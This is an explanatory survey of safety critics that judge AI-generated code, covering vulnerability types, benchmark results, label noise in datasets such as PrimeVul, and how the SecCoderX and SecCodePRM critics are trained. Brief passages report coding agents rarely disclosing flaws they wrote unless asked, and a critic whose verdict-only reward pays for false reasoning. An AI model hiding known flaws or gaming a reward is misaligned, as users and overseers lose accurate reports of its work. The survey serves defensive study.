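# Safety critics for AI-generated code: how they are trained, what they catch and how they are tested

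## What a safety critic does, and which flaws it looks for

A safety critic is a machine-learning model that reads code written by another model, called the generator, and judges whether the code is safe. The critic and the generator may be derived from the same language model or from different ones.

Code generators have become ordinary tools within about five years. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the interest to 2021, when OpenAI released Codex, a language model specialised for code, and GitHub built its Copilot assistant on it. Those early systems mostly finished the line a programmer was typing. Today's coding agents let a language model open and edit a project's files and run the result. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 68% of more than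 15,000 professional developers used such agents daily at work. The models learn mainly from public code, and Ji and colleagues noted in 2024 that model makers seldom used security as a benchmark in training. The usual benchmarks tested whether the code worked.

### One function, judged in three forms

Suppose a developer asks for a web address from which users can download reports, and the generator writes this in Python:

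```python
REPORTS = "/srv/reports"

@app.get("/download")
def download():
    name = request.args["name"]
    path = os.path.join(REPORTS, name)
    return send_file(path)
```

A request for `march.pdf` returns the right file, and every ordinary test passes. But `..` in a file path means "the folder above", so a request for `../../etc/passwd` leaves the reports folder and returns the server's list of user accounts. A request for `/etc/passwd` also works, because `os.path.join` discards its first argument when the second begins with a slash. This flaw, called path traversal, is CWE-22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weakness types that the non-profit MITRE maintains. The fix is to resolve the path to its final form and refuse anything outside the reports folder.

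A critic can rate this function with a number, such as 0.08 on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). *SecCodePRM* (2026) describes a process reward model, a critic that scores each step of unfinished code as the generator writes it. It derives the score from the gap between its raw outputs for "safe" and "vulnerable". On the download function, the score should stay high while the code only reads `name`, and drop once the code starts to build the unchecked path. Numbers are easy to compare, so they suit ranking ten candidate versions or training the generator, but a developer can't tell from a score of 0.08 what to repair.

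A verdict with reasons is more useful to that developer: "Unsafe, CWE-22. `name` comes from the request and reaches `send_file` without a check on the final path." Some critics are told which type of weakness to look for. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) presents SecCoderX, whose critic receives a CWE along with the code. This narrows the question and probably makes it easier, but somebody has to know beforehand which weakness to ask about.

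The written review is the form that human colleagues use:

> A caller can pass `../../etc/passwd` or an absolute path and read any file the server process can read. The function should resolve the joined path and return an error unless it lies under `REPORTS`. Any visitor can also download any report, so the function needs an ownership check if reports belong to particular users.

In a review, a critic can point out more than one problem, suggest a fix and state when a complaint applies. A review is also the hardest form of output to grade, because it can mix correct and incorrect remarks.

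### Counting a critic's errors

Testers can measure how often a critic is right only if they have ground truth, which is independent evidence of whether each piece of code is flawed. For path traversal, Sun and colleagues get this evidence by attacking the running application. They send file names in several forms (plain, URL-encoded, double-encoded, with backslashes, as absolute paths) and count an attack as successful only if the application reads a planted marker file or writes the attacker's content outside its intended folder. A successful attack proves that the flaw exists, but if every attack fails, the code may still have a flaw that the tests did not reach.

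Running attacks takes work because somebody has to adapt them to each application. It takes less work to use a static analyzer, a program such as CodeQL or Bandit that checks source code against written rules without running it. Many teams use one as a safety check in its own right. Static analyzers miss some real flaws and flag some safe code, as Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) acknowledges of all such tools, including Veracode's own.

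Unsafe code that the critic passes is a miss, and safe code that it flags is a false alarm. Recall is the share of unsafe code that the critic flags, so a recall of 80% means a miss rate of 20%. Precision is the share of flagged code that is unsafe. Neither figure means much alone. For example, a critic that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all the code that is unsafe. When nearly all code is safe, even an accurate critic can raise more false alarms than correct flags.

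### How often generators write vulnerable code

The base rate depends heavily on the tasks that a study sets. Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, gives each model single functions with a part cut out and a comment describing what belongs there, says nothing about security, and runs its own static analyzer on the result. The summer 2026 edition had 80 such tasks, covering four programming languages and only four CWE types:

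- SQL injection, where user input changes a database command (CWE-89)
- weak cryptography (CWE-327)
- cross-site scripting, where user input ends up as live code in a web page (CWE-80)
- log injection, where user input forges entries in a log file (CWE-117)

For October 2026, Veracode (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 62% across 18 models on the same languages and CWE types, up from 56% in July. The average model therefore left a detectable flaw in 38% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest pass rate, at 73%. Veracode built each task to have a secure and an insecure solution, so these results are a poor estimate for everyday code, where many functions offer no opportunity for a security flaw. It also chose flaws that its analyzer can check accurately, and it did not test whether the code worked.

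The improvement may also be smaller than the October release suggests. The release lists 73% as a record and 68% as the previous high, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. The best score therefore rose by one point in a year, which is less than the 1.25 points a single task is worth. The average has changed more, but the July snapshot covered 11 models and the October one 18, so part of the change may come from the choice of models.

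Harder tasks give much worse results. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the surrounding code at three scales (a function, a file and a whole source tree) and asked six frontier agents to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether attacks on it succeeded. The best agent wrote working, secure code in 25.1% of the 450 tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol passed the functional tests on about 89% of tasks but both sets of tests on only about 25%, so in nearly two thirds of all tasks its code worked but still contained the vulnerability. Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases when selecting the public vulnerabilities, so these rates, like Veracode's, are not typical of ordinary code.

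Perhaps the closest estimate of how often AI-written code in circulation has weaknesses comes from a 2024 study cited by Ji and colleagues. It examined 452 Copilot-written snippets from public projects and found weaknesses in 32.8% of the Python snippets and 24.5% of the JavaScript ones, though the models that wrote them are long out of date.

Telling the generator to be careful did not remove the need for a critic when Wu and colleagues tried it with four of their agents. They added one sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for three agents and by about one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even with the best agent, GPT-5.6-Sol, that share stayed below half.

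The study by Sun and colleagues is a decent argument for making review a separate step from writing code. Agents that had just written a known vulnerability named it in 69.9% of cases when asked whether their code contained any bugs. They seldom mentioned it unasked; the agent that did so most often warned of the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and three of the five agents never did. The experiment covered 20 tasks in C and C++, and the agents reviewed only vulnerable code, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

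This evidence is less clear on whether the reviewer should also be a separate model. Wu and colleagues argue that it should, because their agents succeeded on different tasks. 44.0% of the tasks were secured by at least one of the six agents, compared with 25.1% by the best agent alone. But that comparison measures how well models write secure code, which may not predict how well they review it. The results of Sun and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise a flaw that it does not avoid in its own code.

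### Flaws sorted by what a reader must know

CWE numbers are an awkward way to choose a critic's targets, because the same number can cover both a flaw that is easy to catch and one that is nearly impossible to catch. It is more useful to sort flaws by what a reader of the code would have to know to see them. Veracode separates flaws that appear in local patterns from those that depend on data flow, and Wu and colleagues separate local checks from policies that no specification states. Together, these distinctions give a rough order of difficulty.

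| What the reader must know | The download function as an example | How often generators avoided such flaws |
|---|---|---|
| A local pattern | The unchecked path stands two lines from the file access | Veracode: weak cryptography 87%, SQL injection 84%. Wu and colleagues: memory safety 34% |
| Data flow across functions | One file reads `name` from the request, another opens the path | Veracode: cross-site scripting 18%, log injection 13% |
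| Rules of the whole application | Every other page checks who owns a report, and this one does not | Wu and colleagues: access control 18% |
| Intent | Nobody has written down whether reports are public | Wu and colleagues: requests to forbidden destinations 2.4%, information exposure 0.7% |

The percentages can be compared only within a study. Veracode's rates by flaw type average about 50%, below the 62% for the October models, so they seem to include older models from the series. The last row of the table is based on 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities, and its 0.7% is one success in 144 attempts. All of these figures are for writing code, and the order of difficulty may be different for a critic reviewing it.

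The evidence for a local pattern lies on a few neighbouring lines. A database query that keeps user input separate from the command is safer than one that combines them, whatever data passes through it, so a model can memorize the safe form. Models can still write the unsafe form, however. In one case that Wu and colleagues trace, Kimi-K3 wrote a file importer that parsed uploaded text with a loader able to create arbitrary objects. The code passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Two other agents used the safe version of the same loader, a difference of one line.

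Data-flow flaws are harder to catch because whether a line is dangerous depends on where its input comes from. A critic that receives a single function cannot determine whether the argument `name` holds a constant or untrusted user input. It can guess from the variable's name, or flag every such line and accept the false alarms. The boundary between data-flow flaws and local patterns is not firm, and Veracode has described cross-site scripting both ways. In its summer report, the company treated it as a data-flow problem that more training data would not solve. In October, after the pass rate had risen from 15% to 18%, it called cross-site scripting the flaw most open to pattern recognition. Both descriptions can be true of different code, since a program that escapes all text on output is safe wherever the text came from.

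Rules that apply to the whole application may not appear in the function under review, but they can be found elsewhere in the project. If forty pages check ownership and the forty-first does not, a critic with access to the other forty has evidence that a check is missing. The application's intent is not there to be found in the same way. Veracode left path manipulation (CWE-73) out of its test for this reason: a model can write a generic path check but cannot determine which paths the application regards as legitimate. The download function is an easy case because `REPORTS` specifies the permitted folder. Without that constant, the application's owner would have to say which paths are allowed. A larger critic will not solve this problem, but a written statement of what the software should allow might.

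*The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, a 2026 study by the security firm Theori, counted flaws in 28 AI-written applications using Xint, a scanner that Theori sells. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built 27 small applications, and the 28th was an AI rewrite of a mature PHP message board. Theori reduced 8,827 raw detections to 434 findings. The most common class, at 21%, was resource exhaustion, which includes lists of unlimited length, missing caps on requests, and work that blocks the whole server. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security in *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that dealing with such flaws requires knowing the system's limits, such as how many requests per second it should handle. Often no file in the project contains that number, so much of this class falls under intent.

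Theori had expected injection flaws everywhere and reports that they "barely showed up". That holds for the small applications, where the study's chart implies that 3 of 196 findings were of the cross-site scripting type, but the chart implies 32 of 238 in the rewrite, plus 9 cases of command or code injection. Access-control flaws made up 11% of findings in the small builds and 28% in the rewrite. Theori's explanation is that checking whether a user owns a post involves only nearby code, while a large application has permission rules in hundreds of places and a few get missed.

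This explanation is plausible, but the comparison includes only one large application, which also differs from the others in age and purpose. Wu and colleagues saw no decline in security when agents had to write a whole source tree instead of one function, so size alone may not be the cause. All the findings come from one scanner, so their distribution partly reflects which flaws that scanner detects well.

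Flaws in resource limits and access control are the most frequent, but a builder who chose a critic's targets by severity would start with secrets. Of the 23 critical findings in Theori's small applications, 11 concerned secrets, such as default keys left in the code that let an attacker forge a login. Many of these flaws are visible within a single file, so a critic that reads one file at a time has a fair chance of finding them.

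### Vulnerable code and harmful code

All the flaws so far are accidents. The developer asked for something legitimate and got it, but an outsider can use the code against its owner. "Unsafe code" can also mean code that a user requests for a harmful purpose, such as ransomware, or code that itself does something harmful, such as a package that secretly sends passwords to a stranger.

A critic trained to find vulnerabilities is poorly suited to judging harmful requests or harmful content. Well-written ransomware uses strong encryption and checks its inputs, so it could score very well for avoiding CWE-327 and CWE-22. The download function above is dangerous to run on a public server, but it is not malicious. A critic has to see the request as well as the code to judge whether the request is harmful. To judge harmful content, it has to work out what the program does when it runs as designed.

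The categories overlap in deliberate backdoors that an attacker has made to look like careless mistakes. The code may be identical in both cases, so a critic that reads only the code can report the vulnerability but cannot tell why it is there. SecCodePRM and SecCoderX both learn from code labeled for vulnerabilities, so a high score from either is not evidence about a program's purpose.

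## Collecting labelled examples of safe and unsafe code

A critic learns to recognise vulnerabilities from thousands of pieces of code already labelled safe or unsafe. Builders usually take the training and test data from the same source, so wrong labels affect both, and a critic that has learned the labellers' mistakes scores well for repeating them.

### Five sources of labels

The largest datasets take their labels from security fixes in open-source projects. Developers record these fixes as commits, which preserve the code before and after each change. Researchers usually label every function changed in such a commit as vulnerable in its old version and safe in its new one. But developers change other things in the same commit. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found functions where only the spacing had changed or an unrelated feature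 had been added, others that changed only to match a repair elsewhere, and flaws spread over several functions, none of which was vulnerable by itself. An older audit by Croft and colleagues found that 20 to 71% of labels in such datasets were inaccurate, according to Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*.

Static analyzers produce labels cheaply and point to a line, but a critic trained on their output also learns their misses and false alarms. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) tested Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder on real C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable. The analyzers were 50.8 to 51.3% accurate, so their labels would have been close to random on that code. The test did not include CodeQL, and analyzers may do better on flaws that follow a simple local pattern.

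Expert annotation gives the most accurate labels if the experts examine each function. For Devign, also distributed as part of CodeXGLUE, people judged only whether a commit was about security, and every function in it was then labelled by the usual rule. Ding and colleagues could confirm only 24% of Devign's "vulnerable" labels. Careful annotation is slow, so the best hand-labelled set, SVEN, has only about 1,600 functions and covers nine CWE types.

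Anyone who inserts a flaw on purpose knows exactly where it is. OpenAI used inserted bugs to train a critic that writes reviews. But inserted flaws may not resemble the ones that programmers or models produce by accident. Ding and colleagues similarly object that the older synthetic collections Juliet and SARD don't capture the complexity of real code.

A stronger model can also add written reasoning to existing labels. For SecCoderX, GPT-4.1 was given each label and then wrote an explanation for it. Some of the examples came from DiverseVul, a commit-based dataset in which about 40% of the "vulnerable" labels are wrong, according to figures that Ding and colleagues cite. Unless the developers filtered out the mislabelled examples, GPT-4.1 had to explain flaws that did not exist, and the critic was trained on those explanations.

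### What the main datasets contain

Ding and colleagues had three people examine 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets and took the majority opinion. For BigVul, they reused an earlier team's figure. The sizes of BigVul, ReposVul and PreciseBugs below are for the training portions that *SecCodePRM* lists.

| Dataset | Languages | Size | Vulnerable and fixed pairs | "Vulnerable" labels confirmed |
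|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | C, C++ | 8,700 vulnerable, 150,922 safe | No | 25% |
| SVEN | C, C++, Python | 803 vulnerable, 803 safe | Yes | 94% |
| PrimeVul | C, C++ | 6,968 vulnerable, 228,800 safe | 5,480 pairs | 86% or 92%, by labelling rule |
| ReposVul | C, C++ (four languages in full) | 785 vulnerable, 11,830 safe | No | Not in the audit |
| PreciseBugs | C, C++, Python, Go, Rust, Java family | 19,579 vulnerable, 19,579 safe | Yes | Not in the audit |

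PreciseBugs combines bugs from project trackers with bugs that a program injected. Its training examples average more than 19,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) and ReposVul's examples average roughly 11,000 to 13,000, compared with about 1,500 in PrimeVul's pairs. The longer examples make PreciseBugs and ReposVul better suited to flaws that cross functions or files.

R2Vul is a 2025 dataset by Weyssow and colleagues, who also trained a detector of the same name. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, the paper on SecCoderX, uses R2Vul, PrimeVul and CrossVul for their low label noise. That description is hard to accept for CrossVul, since Ding and colleagues list only 47.8% of its "vulnerable" labels as correct. In the SecCoderX tests, the R2Vul detector reached an F1 of 78.8% on R2Vul and 59.7% on PrimeVul. GPT-4.1,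 which had no special training on either dataset, scored 64.6% and 59.9%. Most of the detector's lead on R2Vul therefore seems to come from training on that dataset.

Pairing safe and vulnerable versions of the same code removes some accidental clues. In BigVul the vulnerable examples average 720 tokens and the safe ones 256, so a critic could score well by flagging long functions. The gap is even wider in the unpaired part of PrimeVul, and SecCodePRM's developers left both BigVul and that part of PrimeVul out of training. Pairing does not remove the length clue completely. In a pool of 5,705 C and C++ pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk assembled, partly from PrimeVul, the fixed version was longer 87.5% of the time.

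### What PrimeVul changed

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul in 2024 by merging BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul and relabelling the contents under stricter rules. A function counts as vulnerable if it is the only function that a security commit changed. It also counts if it is named in the National Vulnerability Database, a public register where experts describe known vulnerabilities. If the database names only the file, the function counts if the commit changed no other function in that file. The team dropped commits that met none of these conditions.

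Under the database rule, 92% of labels were correct, compared with 86% under the single-function rule. With samples of 50, the true rate behind the 92% figure could be from about 81 to 97%, so PrimeVul's labels may be as accurate as SVEN's or noticeably less accurate. The audit covered only "vulnerable" labels. A function is labelled "safe" if it is a repaired version or if the commit did not change it, and it can still contain an unreported flaw.

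The stricter rules make the labels more reliable, but they also favour vulnerabilities that a developer can repair in one place, so the dataset probably has too few flaws that span several functions. Even a correct label may be impossible to infer from the function alone. *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unchecked memory copy, which is harmless if the calling function has already validated the length.

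PrimeVul also excludes duplicates. Exact copies of training functions made up 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 18.9% in CVEfixes. DiverseVul still had 3.3% after its own clean-up, which missed copies that differed only in spacing. Ding and colleagues removed spacing before comparing functions in PrimeVul and found no remaining copies. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also reports that the three PrimeVul subsets it uses share no functions. Comparing functions without their spacing still misses a copy with one renamed variable.

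The last change was to split the data by date. The oldest 80% of the functions are for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, and functions from the same commit stay together. Under a random split, a critic could be trained on a repaired function and then tested on its older, vulnerable version. Date seems to matter, since Lbath and Amini's detector was right 66.2% of the time on held-out parts of the training data and 60.0% on the newer test set. But a split by date controls only the training done by the critic's builder, and the underlying language model may have been trained on both versions years earlier.

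Earlier detectors did much worse on PrimeVul. StarCoder2, a model with seven billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.3% when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on BigVul. The same detector scored 3.1% on PrimeVul, and training on PrimeVul raised that only to 18.1%. With its threshold set to flag at most 0.5% of safe functions, the retrained model missed about 90% of the vulnerable ones. Ding and colleagues changed the labelling, the handling of duplicates and the train-test split together, and PrimeVul also has a smaller share of vulnerable functions, which lowers F1 on its own. Their figures do not show how much each change contributed to the drop.

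### Results on PrimeVul in 2026

Most recent work reports the share of pairs in which a detector flags the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. GPT-4 did this for 12.9% of pairs in 2024, and newer general models have not done much better. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, each got between 7 and 18% right on Cichoń and Dmitruk's sample of 200 PrimeVul pairs. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports 8.3 to 10.6% for earlier detection methods based on language models.

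Specialised systems do somewhat better. Fang and colleagues used several agents to trace data through the whole project and got 122 of 435 pairs right, or 28%, compared with 96 for the best earlier method they tested. Lbath and Amini trained a small classifier on the internal activations of a language model. It got 22.3% of pairs right in about a second per function, but it also flagged 40% of the safe functions. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, but it would also reverse the labels in 25%, compared with only 2.3% for the classifier. Lbath and Amini could not reproduce the 33.8% published for a rival system, VulTriage, and got at most 26.0%.

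SecCodePRM reports judging 93.7% of pairs correctly, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The same critic had an accuracy of 72% on four CWE types in SVEN, where the labels are cleaner. Label noise also limits a good critic's score. If 8 to 14% of PrimeVul's "vulnerable" labels are wrong, a critic that judged every function correctly would be marked wrong on those pairs and score only about 86 to 92%. The audit behind that estimate was small, so this argument is only suggestive.

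SecCodePRM also lists 854 vulnerable and 854 safe test functions, while the release that Lbath and Amini used has 435 of each. Somebody may have entered the total twice, or the split may be different. The first step would be to rule out overlap between the training and test functions. Until another team reproduces the result, it is weak evidence that commit labels can produce a critic this accurate.

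### Turning a fix into labelled steps

A label for a whole function does not tell a critic where the flaw is. SecCodePRM needs a label for every step, and its developers derive these by comparing the vulnerable and fixed versions. The download function from the previous section shows how this works, with blank lines added:

```python
REPORTS = "/srv/reports"

@app.get("/download")
def download():
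    name = request.args["name"]

    path = os.path.join(REPORTS, name)

    return send_file(path)
```

Splitting the code at blank lines gives four fragments. The method discards fragments that are empty or contain only comments, and merges those that make little sense alone. A variable declaration joins the next fragment, so the `REPORTS` line becomes part of the step that reads `name`, leaving three steps. In C, a lone `return 0;` would join the fragment before it. Two fragments can merge only if they have the same label, so the method must label them by comparison with the fixed version before merging.

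Suppose that the developer repairs the function by changing the middle step to `path = os.path.join(REPORTS, os.path.basename(name))`, which discards any folders in the requested name. An alignment algorithm finds the longest stretches of text that both versions share, and whatever is left over forms the set of differences, Δ. Each step s_t of the vulnerable version then gets a label y_t:

- y_t = 0 (vulnerable) if s_t overlaps with Δ
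- y_t = 1 (secure) otherwise

Only the step that builds `path` overlaps with Δ, so only that step gets the label 0. Every step of the fixed version gets 1. These labels make sense here because the critic learns to lower its score where the code combines the folder with unchecked input.

Now suppose that the developer leaves the existing lines alone and inserts a check before the path is built:

```python
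    if "/" in name:
        abort(400)
```

This also stops the attack, but Δ now contains only text that is missing from the vulnerable version, so none of that version's steps overlap with it. Taken literally, the rule labels all three steps secure, and the critic is trained to treat the vulnerable function as safe.

SecCodePRM's description gives no separate rule for insertions, so implementations could handle them in different ways. One could mark the old step next to the inserted lines, but then the label would depend on where the developer left blank lines. Another could apply the method's rule for unpaired data and give every step the function's overall label, which would mark the harmless line that reads `name` as unsafe. A better rule would mark the first operation that the missing check should have protected. In this example, that is the step that builds `path`, because the code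 before it doesn't show a critic reading from top to bottom that the check is missing.

Fixes of this kind are probably not rare. SecCoderX's developers describe most security fixes as additions, such as a new condition. The fixed version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, which also suggests that additions are common, although a longer version may also contain rewritten lines. *Learning to Focus* (2025), which also derives labels for regions of code from PrimeVul's commits, uses only samples with at least one modified line. If "modified" excludes pure additions, this choice avoids wrong labels by leaving out many of the vulnerabilities caused by missing checks.

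An unrelated edit causes the opposite error. Suppose the commit rewrites the path line and also changes the last line to `return send_file(path, as_attachment=True)`, so browsers save the report instead of displaying it. The rule marks both steps.

| Step in the vulnerable version | Path line rewritten | Check inserted (literal reading) | Path line rewritten, plus unrelated edit |
|---|---|---|---|
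| Reads `name` | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| Builds `path` | Vulnerable | Secure | Vulnerable |
| Sends the file | Secure | Secure | Vulnerable |

PrimeVul's stricter rules do not prevent this. They exclude many commits that changed other functions, but they accept a single function with one security edit and five cosmetic ones. The function's label is then correct while several of its step labels are wrong, so the audit's figures of 86% and 92% do not apply to step labels.

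The method can also extend a vulnerable label to every function that calls the flawed one, and to the callers of those functions. This makes sense for a function like `download`, which passes a visitor's input to a flawed helper called `open_report`. But the steps of a scheduled job that calls `open_report("weekly.pdf")` also get the vulnerable label, even though the job is safe because no attacker controls the file name. In the fixed version of the project, the same steps get the secure label. If the helper's code comes later in the file, a critic that reads from the top gets identical text with opposite labels and cannot tell the two cases apart.

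### Human-written training code, model-written target code

Commit datasets contain code that people wrote, released and later repaired, but a safety critic has to judge new code from a model. Human-written and model-written code differ in the kinds of flaw they contain. The CWE types that SecCodePRM lists for PrimeVul include many memory errors but not SQL injection (CWE-89), log injection (CWE-117) or hard-coded credentials (CWE-798). Veracode tests generators for SQL injection and log injection, and secrets made up nearly half of the critical findings in Theori's small AI-written applications.

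Each flaw in a commit dataset got past its author and any reviewers before somebody found it and considered it worth fixing. So flaws that a reviewer would have spotted immediately rarely appear in public security commits, though they can appear in a model's first draft.

Safe code may also look different from unsafe code. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 67 models to tell the vulnerable version of a pair from the fixed one. On pairs of nearly equal length, the median classifier ranked 78% correctly. On 125 pairs in which the fix removed code, the median fell to 55%, close to chance. The classifiers had learned to recognise the kind of code that patches add. A critic that learned the same pattern could pass model-written code that contains many checks, even if none of them stops the attack.

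SecCoderX provides some indirect evidence on how well commit labels transfer to AI-generated code. It trained a critic from the general model Qwen3-8B, mostly on commit data, and tested both models on four datasets. Training raised F1 from 41.4 to 62.0% on PrimeVul and from 55.3 to 71.8% on R2Vul, both of which had supplied training data. On ProSec, whose code comes from language models, F1 barely changed, from 69.1 to 69.3%. Recall rose from 77 to 89% but precision fell from 63 to 57%, so the trained critic mainly flagged more code. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of who wrote the code, because ProSec also differs from the other datasets in other ways and the untrained model already did well on it.

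Adding model-written code to the training data can create a new shortcut. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) took 3,289 samples from PrimeVul and had the model DeepSeek-R1 repair the vulnerable code, then checked the repairs with CodeQL and inspected a sample by hand. They used the resulting dataset, PrimeVul+, to train generators, and the design is reasonable for that purpose. But if the dataset were used to train a critic, the vulnerable examples would be human-written and the safe ones model-written. The critic could tell them apart by DeepSeek-R1's style, and would then tend to mark code from similar models as safe whether or not it is.

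A builder can avoid this by taking the safe and unsafe examples from the generator that the critic will judge. Labelling these examples takes more work, because no later commit shows where the flaw was, so somebody has to attack the code or review it. Even a few hundred such examples, kept out of training, would show whether a critic that does well on commit data also works on the generator's code.

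## Training a critic that returns a score or a verdict

Critics trained on the same labelled code can work quite differently. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* and *SecCodePRM*, both from February 2026, start from small open Qwen models and share some training data. The first paper's SecCoderX critic writes an analysis that ends with "Vulnerable" or "Not Vulnerable". SecCodePRM gives each step of the code a number, without writing any text.

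### Learning from written analyses

The SecCoderX critic begins as Qwen3-8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters. Its developers first fine-tune it, which means adjusting the model until it tends to reproduce a set of example answers. GPT-4.1 wrote about 37,000 of these answers, for code in nine languages. Each has three stages, and for the download function an answer could run like this:

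- **Understand:** the function reads a file name from the request, joins it to the reports folder and returns the file.
- **Speculate:** path traversal (CWE-22) is plausible because a visitor chooses the name. Missing authorization (CWE-862) is plausible because any visitor can call the function.
- **Analyse:** nothing checks the final path, so `../` leaves the folder and CWE-22 is present.

The verdict follows on a separate line. GPT-4.1 was told not to use the label and CWE it was given, but the required output already included the final answer. Every example therefore ends with the dataset's verdict, whether or not GPT-4.1 could have found the flaw alone. A reader cannot tell whether GPT-4.1 discovered a flaw or worked backwards from the answer.

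It is also unclear which datasets' labels GPT-4.1 was explaining. The main text of the paper lists PrimeVul and DiverseVul, while the appendix lists PrimeVul and CrossVul. DiverseVul and CrossVul both contain many wrong labels, so in either case some of the explanations probably describe flaws that do not exist.

### Learning from right and wrong verdicts

Next, the developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward determines which kinds of answer become more likely. Their algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. It works as follows:

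1. The critic receives a function from R2Vul and a CWE, and writes ten analyses with enough randomness that they differ.
2. An analysis earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the analysis's advantage.
4. The algorithm makes the text of analyses with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

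If three of the ten verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each correct analysis has an advantage of about 1.5 and each wrong one about −0.65. If all ten verdicts agree, every advantage is zero, so under GRPO the critic learns only from functions on which its verdicts still differ.

The reward depends only on the verdict, so a critic can be rewarded for false reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a TensorFlow function that stores counts for numbered batches is labeled CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write). The untrained Qwen3-8B correctly observes that the code checks the batch number against its upper limit before writing, and concludes that the function is safe. The trained critic falsely states that the write comes before the check, and concludes that the function is vulnerable. The developers present this as an improvement, and the GRPO reward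 would give 1 to the false reading and 0 to the accurate one. The function may well be vulnerable for a reason neither analysis mentions, since nothing in the printed code rejects a negative batch number.

### How much each part of the training helped

The developers also tested versions of the critic with parts of the training left out. The figures are averages over the PrimeVul, SVEN, ProSec and R2Vul datasets.

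| Version of the critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 61.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on labels alone | 62.1% | 49.3% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's analyses | 64.3% | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| Analyses, then GRPO | 59.4% | 81.2% | 67.9% |
| Analyses, then GRPO, without the CWE | 54.0% | 78.8% | 64.0% |

Training on labels alone made Qwen3-8B worse. By default, the model reasons before it answers, and examples that contain only a verdict probably taught it to skip the reasoning. GPT-4.1's analyses helped despite their doubtful origin.

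GRPO mainly made the critic flag more code. Most of the gain in F1 came from R2Vul, the dataset SecCoderX's developers used for GRPO, although they interpret the gain as better generalisation to unseen code. F1 rose by 14.4 points on R2Vul and by 5.7 points on PrimeVul, which had supplied fine-tuning examples. It rose by about half a point on SVEN and ProSec, which the developers do not list as training data. F1 also rewards frequent flagging. On a test set where half the code is vulnerable, a critic that flags everything scores 66.7%, only slightly less than the full critic's average.

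The last row of the table shows the effect of telling the critic which CWE to look for. F1 apparently rises by 3.9 points, but the detailed results without the CWE give identical figures for SVEN and R2Vul to the second decimal, almost certainly because of a copying error. Excluding R2Vul, the average F1 is 63.4% without the CWE and 66.6% with it, a gain of 3.2 points. Most of that gain comes from recall, which rises from 79% to 85%, while precision rises from 53% to 55%.

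SecCoderX can tell its critic which CWE to look for, because its developers created each coding task to provoke a particular one. In everyday code the CWE is unknown, and the ablation suggests that the critic loses only a little without it. However, the critic performed poorly in both conditions. Half the functions in the PrimeVul test are vulnerable, and the critic's precision there was 50% with the CWE and 49% without it, so a function it flagged was about as likely to be vulnerable as one picked at random.

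A builder could instead ask about each CWE separately. SecCoderX's coding tasks cover 24 types, so this would take 24 calls per function. If each question caused a false alarm on 10% of safe functions, and the errors were independent, 92% of safe functions would be flagged at least once. In practice, errors on the same function overlap, so the rate would be lower, but it would still rise with each question.

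Choosing questions based on the code would take less compute. A function that opens files could trigger a question about CWE-22, and one that builds a database query could trigger a question about CWE-89. This works less well for a missing ownership check, because no particular operation in the code shows that a check is needed.

### Scoring the code one step at a time

SecCodePRM begins as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model specialised for code. Its developers add a small output layer that produces two raw numbers, one for "safe" and one for "vulnerable", at the blank line after each step. A standard function called softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. The score of step t is the margin between them:

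r_t = P(safe) − P(vulnerable)

The margin ranges from −1 to 1. If the critic assigns a step a 95% probability of being safe, the margin is 0.9, and at 20% it is −0.6. The critic processes the steps in order, so each margin reflects the earlier steps but not the later ones.

The training labels mark a step as vulnerable if the security fix changed it. For each step, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the critic gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes cost the most. Vulnerable steps make up only about 7% of the steps in PrimeVul's training pairs and 2% in PreciseBugs, and a critic that called every step safe would seldom be wrong. The developers therefore give each class a weight w, which raises the cost of errors on vulnerable steps. In its usual form, such a loss is:

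L = −Σ w(y_t) · log P(y_t | s_1, …, s_t)

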